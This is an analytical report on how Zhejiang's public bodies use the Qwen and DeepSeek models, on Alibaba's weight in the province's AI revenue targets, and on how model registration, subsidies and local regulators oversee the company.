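Hangzhou has chosen DeepSeek for some of its prominent services. The city's first unmanned government service hall uses DeepSeek to guide visitors and check their applications, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou launches its first AI-powered smart government hall* (2025). Hangzhou's 12345 hotline, which takes complaints and questions for the government, also introduced an assistant that uses DeepSeek in April 2025, with a local media platform.

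According to Zheng (2026), the assistant received 62,314 questions in 2025 and answered 59,370 of them, with a reported accuracy of 95.2 percent. The answered questions make up about 95.3 percent of the total, so the "accuracy" may only be the share of questions that got a reply, right or wrong. The assistant handles a small share of the hotline's requests, which totaled 8.63 million in 2024. People take over when the assistant cannot solve a problem. For example, when a public bicycle station failed in November 2025, the system sent the complaint to the bicycle company, which had the power restored by the next day.

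### Courts, health, education and manufacturing

Alibaba Cloud says that Xiaozhi, a Qwen-based assistant, helps judges read files, analyse cases and draft documents. The company does not name the court that uses it, but says the court ranked first in a national smart-court index four years running. *聚焦创造更高水平的数字正义* (高, 2022) reports that Zhejiang's courts had repeatedly topped such an index by 2021, so the customer is probably in Zhejiang.

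Alibaba Cloud claims that judges' average reading time fell by almost 60 percent. It also reports that over about three years, average trial time fell by 36 percent in financial and similar cases, and that judges announced their decision at the hearing in more than 90 percent of them. Qwen probably did not cause all of these results. The three-year period starts around the time of Qwen's release, and by the end of 2021 all 106 of Zhejiang's courts already shared one digital platform and handled more than 98 percent of cases without paper.

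Judges officially remain responsible for their decisions, as China's top judge stressed in comments reported by Caixin Global (2026). Courts mostly use AI for clerical work such as transcripts, case searches and drafting. But a judge who relies on an AI summary could miss something in the file, and a shorter reading time does not show whether that happens.

Zhejiang's courts also use AI that has no documented link to Qwen. A court in Keqiao, a textile district in the city of Shaoxing, developed a system that detects copying by comparing images of fabric patterns, which does not require a large language model. The court opened the system to 560 courts across China in July 2025. China Daily's *Shaoxing's AI-driven copyright review system adopted nationwide* (2025) reports that infringement cases over fabric patterns fell by more than 90 percent in Shaoxing after the system's launch.

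The most prominent health assistant is Ant Group's Anzhen'er, which guides patients to the right department, explains test results and answers medical questions. In a presentation, Alibaba Cloud lists Anzhen'er as an example of AI in public services and says it has 10 million users, but does not name its model. Ant makes its own models, so the listing is not good evidence that Anzhen'er runs on Qwen. The presentation also lists Hangxiaoyi, a Hangzhou tourism assistant with 3 million users, without naming its model.

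There is even less evidence from schools and factories. Zhejiang University has released specialised models since 2023, including one for teaching AI and one for legal work. Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s “Zhihai Series” LLMs for AI-powered Courses in Vertical Domains* presents them as Zhejiang University's own, which leaves open whether they were built on an open-weight model such as Qwen.

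The Hangzhou company Supcon has developed TPT, a model for chemical plants and other process industries. It works with time series, such as temperature and pressure readings recorded over time, according to Zhejiang Daily (2024). A factory that wants to predict faults may need a model like this more than a chatbot. Qwen could still help with manuals, customer service or software. Companies can install it without announcing it, so the lack of documented cases does not mean that factories aren't using it.

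| System | Public body | Supplier | Model | Date | Reported scale or result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xixiaofu 2.0 | Xihu district | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen, 14 billion parameters | July 2024 | 176,000 businesses profiled |
| ZhejiangTravel | Provincial tourism department | Joint laboratory with Alibaba, Huawei and others | Qwen, DeepSeek and others | June 2025 | 12 linked systems |
| Zhezheng | Provincial General Office | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen, DeepSeek and others | By March 2026 | About 2,000 selected documents |
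| Xiaozhi | Probably Zhejiang's courts | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen | By March 2026 | Reading time down almost 60% |
| 12345 assistant | Hangzhou city | Not reported | DeepSeek | April 2025 | 59,370 answers in 2025 |
| Anzhen'er | Provincial health authorities | Ant Group | Not reported | By March 2026 | 10 million users |

All the results in the table come from the suppliers or the public bodies, and none from an outside evaluator. The accounts of the Qwen systems give no contract prices. Binjiang's price schedule gives them for a City Brain platform, but it predates Qwen by more than two years.

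### Policies that create demand

Zhejiang has set targets that require public bodies to find uses for AI. *浙江省加快新场景建设应用 推动科技和产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* calls for at least 300 exemplary uses of AI by the end of 2027. State-owned companies are to offer at least 60 projects, and government services are to account for at least 30 uses with "significant" results, a term the plan does not define. A department can meet such a target by launching an assistant, even if few people use it.

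The plan also calls for government procurement to support new uses of AI, and it gives officials some protection from punishment if an experiment fails. This makes it easier to buy from any AI company, including small ones with little track record. The plan promises fair competition and tells public bodies to choose suppliers through tenders and other competitive methods. It names ModelScope as a platform to develop but reserves no projects for Qwen. One of its most specific targets would benefit Ant instead. By the end of 2027, Anzhen'er's AI versions of well-known doctors are to have handled 240 million consultations and other services.

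Zhejiang also encourages organisations to rent AI computing through the cloud. The same plan calls for pilots of AI cloud services, which Alibaba Cloud is well placed to sell, and sets a combined target of 50 uses for these services, advanced mobile networks and satellite services.

Hangzhou's draft plan of April 2025, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）*, favoured applications built on open Qwen and DeepSeek models. It also called for wider use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, finance, education and city management. Favouring open models helps Alibaba and DeepSeek, both based in Hangzhou, compete with companies that keep their models closed, but it does little to help Qwen compete with DeepSeek.

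### Privacy and surveillance

These systems are useful partly because they combine records that departments used to keep separate, which is also the main privacy concern. Xixiaofu's profiles draw on tax and social insurance data. Many of the 176,000 businesses are presumably one-person firms or family shops, so their business records are also personal records.

The official reply is in the provincial government's *关于深化数字政府建设的实施意见* (2022). It instructs departments to prevent leaks, tampering and misuse of public data, and to supervise the companies that build and run government systems. It also calls for security assessments of new technology and rules on reviewing algorithms. The safeguards are reasonable, but they rely heavily on the same departments that the policy tells to collect and share more data. Outsiders have little way to tell how strictly officials apply them.

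Surveillance is a more serious objection. Introducing its translation of CAICT's report, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that many Chinese local governments focus on detecting and suppressing social unrest early, and that AI models are probably strengthening the surveillance state. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice names Zhejiang's Police Cloud as one of the systems behind predictive policing in China. Binjiang's City Brain order included 567,000 yuan for a platform whose name refers to the sources of police incidents and petitions. Petitions are formal complaints to the authorities, and officials often treat them as a sign of possible unrest.

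The documented systems mostly answer questions and draft text, and there is no evidence here that Zhejiang's police use Qwen. But Alibaba Cloud markets Qwen for monitoring cities. In one product, a resident or inspector uploads a photo of a problem such as a damaged manhole cover, one Qwen model describes it, and another suggests the three most likely categories for the report. The presentation doesn't name a city that uses the product. Reporting a manhole cover is harmless, but officials could use similar software to describe and classify images of people.

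### Dependence on one supplier

A public body that builds its services on Alibaba's cloud may find it hard to leave. Binjiang district's contract shows why, though its supplier may not have been Alibaba. The district agreed to pay about 34.8 million yuan over five years to lease hardware and standard software, which remain the supplier's property. To change supplier afterwards, it would have to lease or buy replacements and move its data.

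Qwen's open weights limit Xihu's dependence on Alibaba Cloud for the model itself. If the two stopped working together, another company could run the same model, which has 14 billion parameters and can fit on a single server. Shanghai's Xuhui district already runs a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on local machines. Courts could also use Faxin, a legal model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in November 2024 (Sprick 2026, *AI for China's Courts*).

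The rest of the system is harder to replace. Xixiaofu depends on its business tags, its policy conditions and its connections to dozens of offices, and a new supplier would have to take these over or rebuild them. A district that wants one of Qwen's closed models also has to keep buying from Alibaba. In its presentation, Alibaba Cloud advises governments to use chips from several makers so that no single maker can hold up their supply. The same reasoning applies to cloud providers, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't extend the advice to them there.

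Zhejiang could depend less on Alibaba Cloud as a contractor by relying more on Digital Zhejiang, although Alibaba has a stake in that company. Digital Zhejiang released its own AI platform in April 2026. Huanqiu reports that the company developed the platform's architecture itself and designed it to address data security and control over models. The company has also sold its services to governments outside Zhejiang, including those of Shaanxi and Chongqing.

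## Alibaba's weight in Zhejiang's AI goals and the oversight it faces

Zhejiang measures its progress in AI mainly by the combined revenue of its "core AI industry", the larger firms that officials class as AI businesses. In May 2025 the province set revenue targets of more than 1 trillion yuan by 2027 and more than 1.2 trillion by 2030.

Some English versions get these figures wrong. One translation of the measures that the Zhejiang Provincial People's Government issued that month gives the 2027 target as 100 trillion yuan, more than ten times the province's economic output. China Daily's *Zhejiang releases measures to support AI industry* gives the correct amount in yuan but converts 1 trillion yuan to $13.85 million instead of about $139 billion.

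Hangzhou's own goals for the end of 2025 were core AI revenue of more than 390 billion yuan, more than 700 larger AI firms, and two world-class foundation models. The revenue figure comes from *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub*, an English summary of the final plan, and Xinhua reported the same number. The Chinese draft from April had asterisks in place of the revenue figure.

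### Results so far

Zhejiang's core AI revenue was 494.4 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, up 22 percent from a year earlier, according to *Zhejiang reports $69b in AI revenue at Wuzhen Summit* (2025). Revenue for the full year was 713.1 billion yuan. In the first five months of 2026, revenue was 338.4 billion yuan, up 23.6 percent, and the province had 2,065 core AI companies, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026).

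Revenue has to grow by about 18 percent a year to get from 713.1 billion to 1 trillion in two years, so the province is on course. The 2030 target of 1.2 trillion is much easier, since Zhejiang would pass it in 2028 if revenue grew by 20 percent a year. gmt8press' *Zhejiang* (2026) reported that the province still kept that target in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in February 2026. Officials may expect growth to slow, or they may prefer a target they are sure to meet.

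It is unclear whether Hangzhou reached 390 billion yuan, which would have been 55 percent of the provincial total. The city's Party leadership has since set a broader goal for 2026 to 2030 of making Hangzhou the country's "first city" for AI innovation, according to a sponsored page in Zhejiang Daily from December 2025. This slogan follows an older one about the digital economy that was equally hard to measure.

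The goal of two world-class models is also vague, since the city's draft does not define "world-class". In November 2025 the province reported that DeepSeek and Qwen both ranked in Artificial Analysis's global top ten. By that standard, Hangzhou had two world-class models, one of them Alibaba's. Alibaba has since released Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026).

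The province also expects its AI computing capacity to reach about 484 EFLOPS by the end of 2028, roughly 2.6 times its July 2026 level. Alibaba will probably affect this figure more than any other company in the province.

### Estimating Alibaba's share

Neither the province nor the city appears to publish Alibaba's share of core AI revenue, but Alibaba's quarterly revenue reports allow a rough comparison. Securities Times gives the company's figures for July to September 2026. Zhejiang's core AI industry earned an average of about 203 billion yuan per quarter in the first five months of that year.

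| Alibaba revenue, July to September 2026 | Billion yuan | Compared with Zhejiang's average quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs and applications | 4.4 | 2% |
| AI-related products | 17.9 | 9% |
| AI cloud and computing services | 61.0 | 30% |
| Whole group | 271.5 | 134% |

The percentages in the last column are not shares of the AI industry. Alibaba earns more than Zhejiang's entire core AI industry, so officials evidently leave out much of the company, presumably including most of its online shopping business. It is unclear how much of the cloud business they count, as Alibaba Cloud also sells ordinary storage, databases and web hosting, which a statistician could reasonably include in the AI industry or leave out.

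*2025年浙江GDP达94545亿元* (鲍, 2026) lists four official fields within core AI revenue: data services, computing services, smart terminals and algorithm models. Ordinary cloud services could fall under either of the first two, but the categories don't make clear whether they count.

Alibaba's own category is also new. According to Alibaba (2026), the company combined its cloud group with T-Head, its chip business, to form AI Cloud and Compute Services in the quarter that ended in June 2026, so the 61 billion yuan covers more than older "cloud revenue" figures did.

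Another problem is that Chinese business statistics generally assign revenue to the place where a legal entity is located. Alibaba operates through many entities, including a T-Head company in Shanghai and a cloud company in Singapore that serves foreign customers. Zhejiang's total therefore probably includes computing power that a Beijing bank buys from a Hangzhou subsidiary, but not what a Hangzhou start-up buys from a subsidiary in another province.

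Finally, revenue totals include some money twice. Suppose a Hangzhou start-up pays Alibaba Cloud 10 million yuan for computing power and uses it to sell 20 million yuan of software. The official total can rise by 30 million yuan, although customers outside the industry paid only 20 million. Alibaba Cloud also sells to other parts of Alibaba, and the province may count those sales too.

A share of 10 to 30 percent seems plausible given all this, but the true figure could be outside that range.

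Alibaba may matter more to the industry's growth than to its size. Alibaba reported cloud and computing revenue of $7.1 billion (about 48 billion yuan) for April to June 2026, up 45 percent, or about 15 billion yuan, from a year earlier. Zhejiang's core AI revenue was rising by about 39 billion yuan per quarter on the same basis, so Alibaba's increase was equal to almost 40 percent of the province's. All the problems above also apply to this comparison.

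The growth rates of the four fields show the same pattern. In the first 11 months of 2025, revenue rose by 35.4 percent in data services and 31.8 percent in computing services, but by only 10.8 percent in smart terminals and 9.9 percent in algorithm models. Zhejiang is home to Qwen and DeepSeek, but Alibaba and DeepSeek give many of their models away, which may explain the slow growth in model revenue. Alibaba earns money when customers rent machines to run the models, so Qwen's success might show up mainly as revenue from computing services.

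Alibaba probably accounts for an even larger share of investment. Zhejiang's core AI firms spent 39 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2025, according to gmt8press' *Zhejiang is creating a model of artificial intelligence innovation* (2025). Alibaba's planned spending on cloud and AI infrastructure averages about 95 billion yuan every nine months. These are different kinds of spending, and Alibaba builds many of its data centres in other provinces, but no start-up in Hangzhou invests on that scale.

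### Alibaba and the "six little dragons"

In early 2025, Chinese media began to call six Hangzhou start-ups the "six little dragons": DeepSeek, the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the game studio Game Science, the brain-interface company BrainCo, and the 3D design company Manycore. Their rise suggests that Zhejiang relies less on Alibaba than it did when Qwen was the province's best-known AI model.

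Officials often give the six much of the credit. Core AI revenue grew by 27.2 percent in January and February 2026, and a provincial website attributed the gains partly to "the rise of technology companies", including the six. The article, which China Daily carries as *Zhejiang AI industry posts strong first-quarter growth* (2026), does not mention Alibaba. The sponsored page in Zhejiang Daily, with pictures from a city-owned investment group, likewise compares the six's importance to Hangzhou with Huawei's importance to Shenzhen.

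Officials usually credit Alibaba and DeepSeek together when they discuss models. In December 2024, before DeepSeek became famous abroad, Zhejiang Daily called Qwen 2.5 the world's strongest open model and praised DeepSeek's coding and mathematics ability. The two also appeared side by side in the provincial figures of November 2025.

The six are too small to explain much of the revenue growth. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said in June 2025 that the company earned more than 1 billion yuan a year, which is about 0.14 percent of the province's core AI revenue for 2025. Even if Unitree has since grown several times larger, its share is tiny. DeepSeek does not publish its revenue. Game Science became famous for a video game, so its sales may not count as AI revenue.

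Older companies do more to spread the financial risk. Hikvision, a Hangzhou maker of surveillance cameras, had revenue of about 92 billion yuan in 2024, and many of its products would count as smart terminals. The company has its own political risks, because the United States has restricted its access to American technology since 2019.

The start-ups also partly depend on Alibaba. Alibaba and Ant both invested in Unitree in 2025, and many smaller AI companies in Hangzhou rent computing power from Alibaba Cloud. Another national campaign against Alibaba like the one of 2020 to 2022 could also affect some of the companies that are supposed to reduce the province's dependence on it.

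Zhejiang's dependence on Alibaba varies with the goal. If Alibaba stopped developing Qwen, the province would still have a leading model in DeepSeek, and public bodies that already use DeepSeek would be barely affected. Alibaba's cloud and investment would be much harder to replace. But the province might come close to its 2027 revenue target even if Alibaba's cloud revenue stopped growing at the end of 2026. Assuming Alibaba provides 40 percent of the growth, Zhejiang would still finish 2027 with roughly 1 trillion yuan. Alibaba's cloud revenue would have to fall for the province to miss the target by a wide margin.

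### How China registers a model

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, a company registers its model in two stages.

The company first tests the model itself. It sends the results to the internet regulator in its home province, together with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial regulator checks these materials and can try out the model. It then forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national regulator, which makes the final decision.

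Under a technical standard from early 2024, the company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

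This process mainly controls the content a model produces for the public. It would reveal little about the automated runs in which Qwen3.8-Max improved its own training, because those took place inside the company and the rules exempt systems that are not open to the public. Zhezheng, the assistant for provincial leaders, is probably exempt for the same reason.

Alibaba opened Qwen to the public on 13 September 2023, after the model passed registration. Until then, the company had offered the chatbot mainly by invitation. Zhejiang Daily attributes the model to a Hangzhou subsidiary, Alibaba DAMO Academy (Hangzhou) Technology, so the application would have gone through Zhejiang's regulator. The national regulator's public list gives each model's name, provider and date, but no test results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well Qwen did in testing, or how closely regulators have examined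 the many versions since.

Registration also helps Alibaba commercially because it gives start-ups a reason to choose registered models such as Qwen. A start-up that builds a chatbot on a registered model can use a simpler procedure, which the provincial regulator completes itself, and in Hangzhou it can also get a higher refund on computing power.

### Rewards for registration and local safety rules

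The province encourages companies to register their models and asks local governments to help with the cost. Hangzhou's April 2025 draft plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）*, proposed a one-off reward of up to 500,000 yuan for each company that registers successfully, based on what it spent on evaluation and related work.

The city seems to have kept the reward. In November 2025 its market regulator and eight other departments issued *杭州市支持平台经济高质量发展若干举措* (2025), a set of measures for platform companies that runs until December 2028. It offers up to 500,000 yuan for a registered model that a company developed itself, up to 5 million for a specialised model and up to 50 million for a general multimodal one. Alibaba is a platform company, so it fits these measures better than it fit most earlier AI subsidies.

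The city's payment of half a million yuan will not change Alibaba's behaviour, but it could persuade a small company to register a model that it might otherwise have offered without approval. The city pays only after the national regulator has approved the model, so it cannot reward companies just for passing an easy local test. Still, the scheme gives officials a reason to want more approvals. Zhejiang had 23 registered models in December 2024 and 50 by September 2025, and the province reports the number as an achievement. It does not appear to publish how many applications failed, which it would also want to do if it counted approvals as a measure of safety.

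Hangzhou's draft discusses safety in a short paragraph near the end. The city proposed to explore a system of AI safety governance that puts "development first". New technologies and business models would get observation and tolerance periods, during which regulators would presumably watch them before deciding whether to act. The city would update its approach as risks changed, and develop standards for data, algorithms, network security and content.

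The argument for observation periods is sensible, since regulators often understand a new technology poorly and a rule written too early may block harmless uses while missing dangerous ones. But the draft does not specify how long the periods would last, which office would do the observing, or what level of risk would end a period early. A leading model's abilities can change a great deal within months, so these details determine whether officials would be supervising it during that time or only delaying regulation.

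Neither the province's 27 measures nor the city's draft contains a safety requirement specific to Qwen, and there seems to be no other local rule of that kind. The draft mentions Qwen only as a basis for open-source development. Zhejiang could, for example, require Alibaba to report serious incidents or to let outside experts test a new model before release, at least as a condition of a training grant. The largest grant in the draft depends on an independent rating of the model's capability, not its safety.

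### Promoting and supervising one company

The conflict of interest is clearest at Hangzhou's market regulator. It enforces trading rules against Alibaba, but it also signed the 2023 cooperation agreement with the company and was the lead department for the 2025 measures. Those measures promise platform companies subsidies, fewer inspections, a "whitelist" and leniency for first or minor violations.

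Some of this is less generous than it sounds, because national law already allows officials to waive penalties for minor violations, and a company may deserve relief if several departments inspect it for the same thing. The measures also provide for compliance guidance for every platform company, and rewards for those that find new ways to stop merchants on their platforms from faking orders or running illegal advertisements. But a bureau that has to help platform companies grow will find it awkward to investigate the largest one. The measures do not exclude Alibaba from any of the lighter treatment or specify how a company gets onto the whitelist or loses its place.

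The first stage of model registration has a similar problem. Zhejiang's internet regulator is an office of the provincial Party committee, whose leaders also set the province's AI goals and court Alibaba. An official there who delayed a new Qwen model would hold up one of the province's best-known products.

The main reply, and a good one, is that the most important powers are national. The national internet regulator makes the final decision on registration. The national market regulator fined Alibaba in 2021, and financial regulators stopped Ant's listing against Hangzhou's obvious interests.

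The reply is less convincing for everyday supervision. National regulators rarely act, and they rely partly on local offices for inspections, complaints and the first review of a model. Beijing also isn't a neutral supervisor, because it wants strong Chinese AI companies and has promoted the sector since before Qwen existed. The crackdown showed that the central government can punish Alibaba severely when it chooses to, but that is different from regularly checking its models under published rules.

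Some US officials worry that Alibaba is too close to the Chinese state. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military with operations against US targets and had given Chinese authorities access to customer data. Alibaba denied the allegations, and the newspaper could not verify them.
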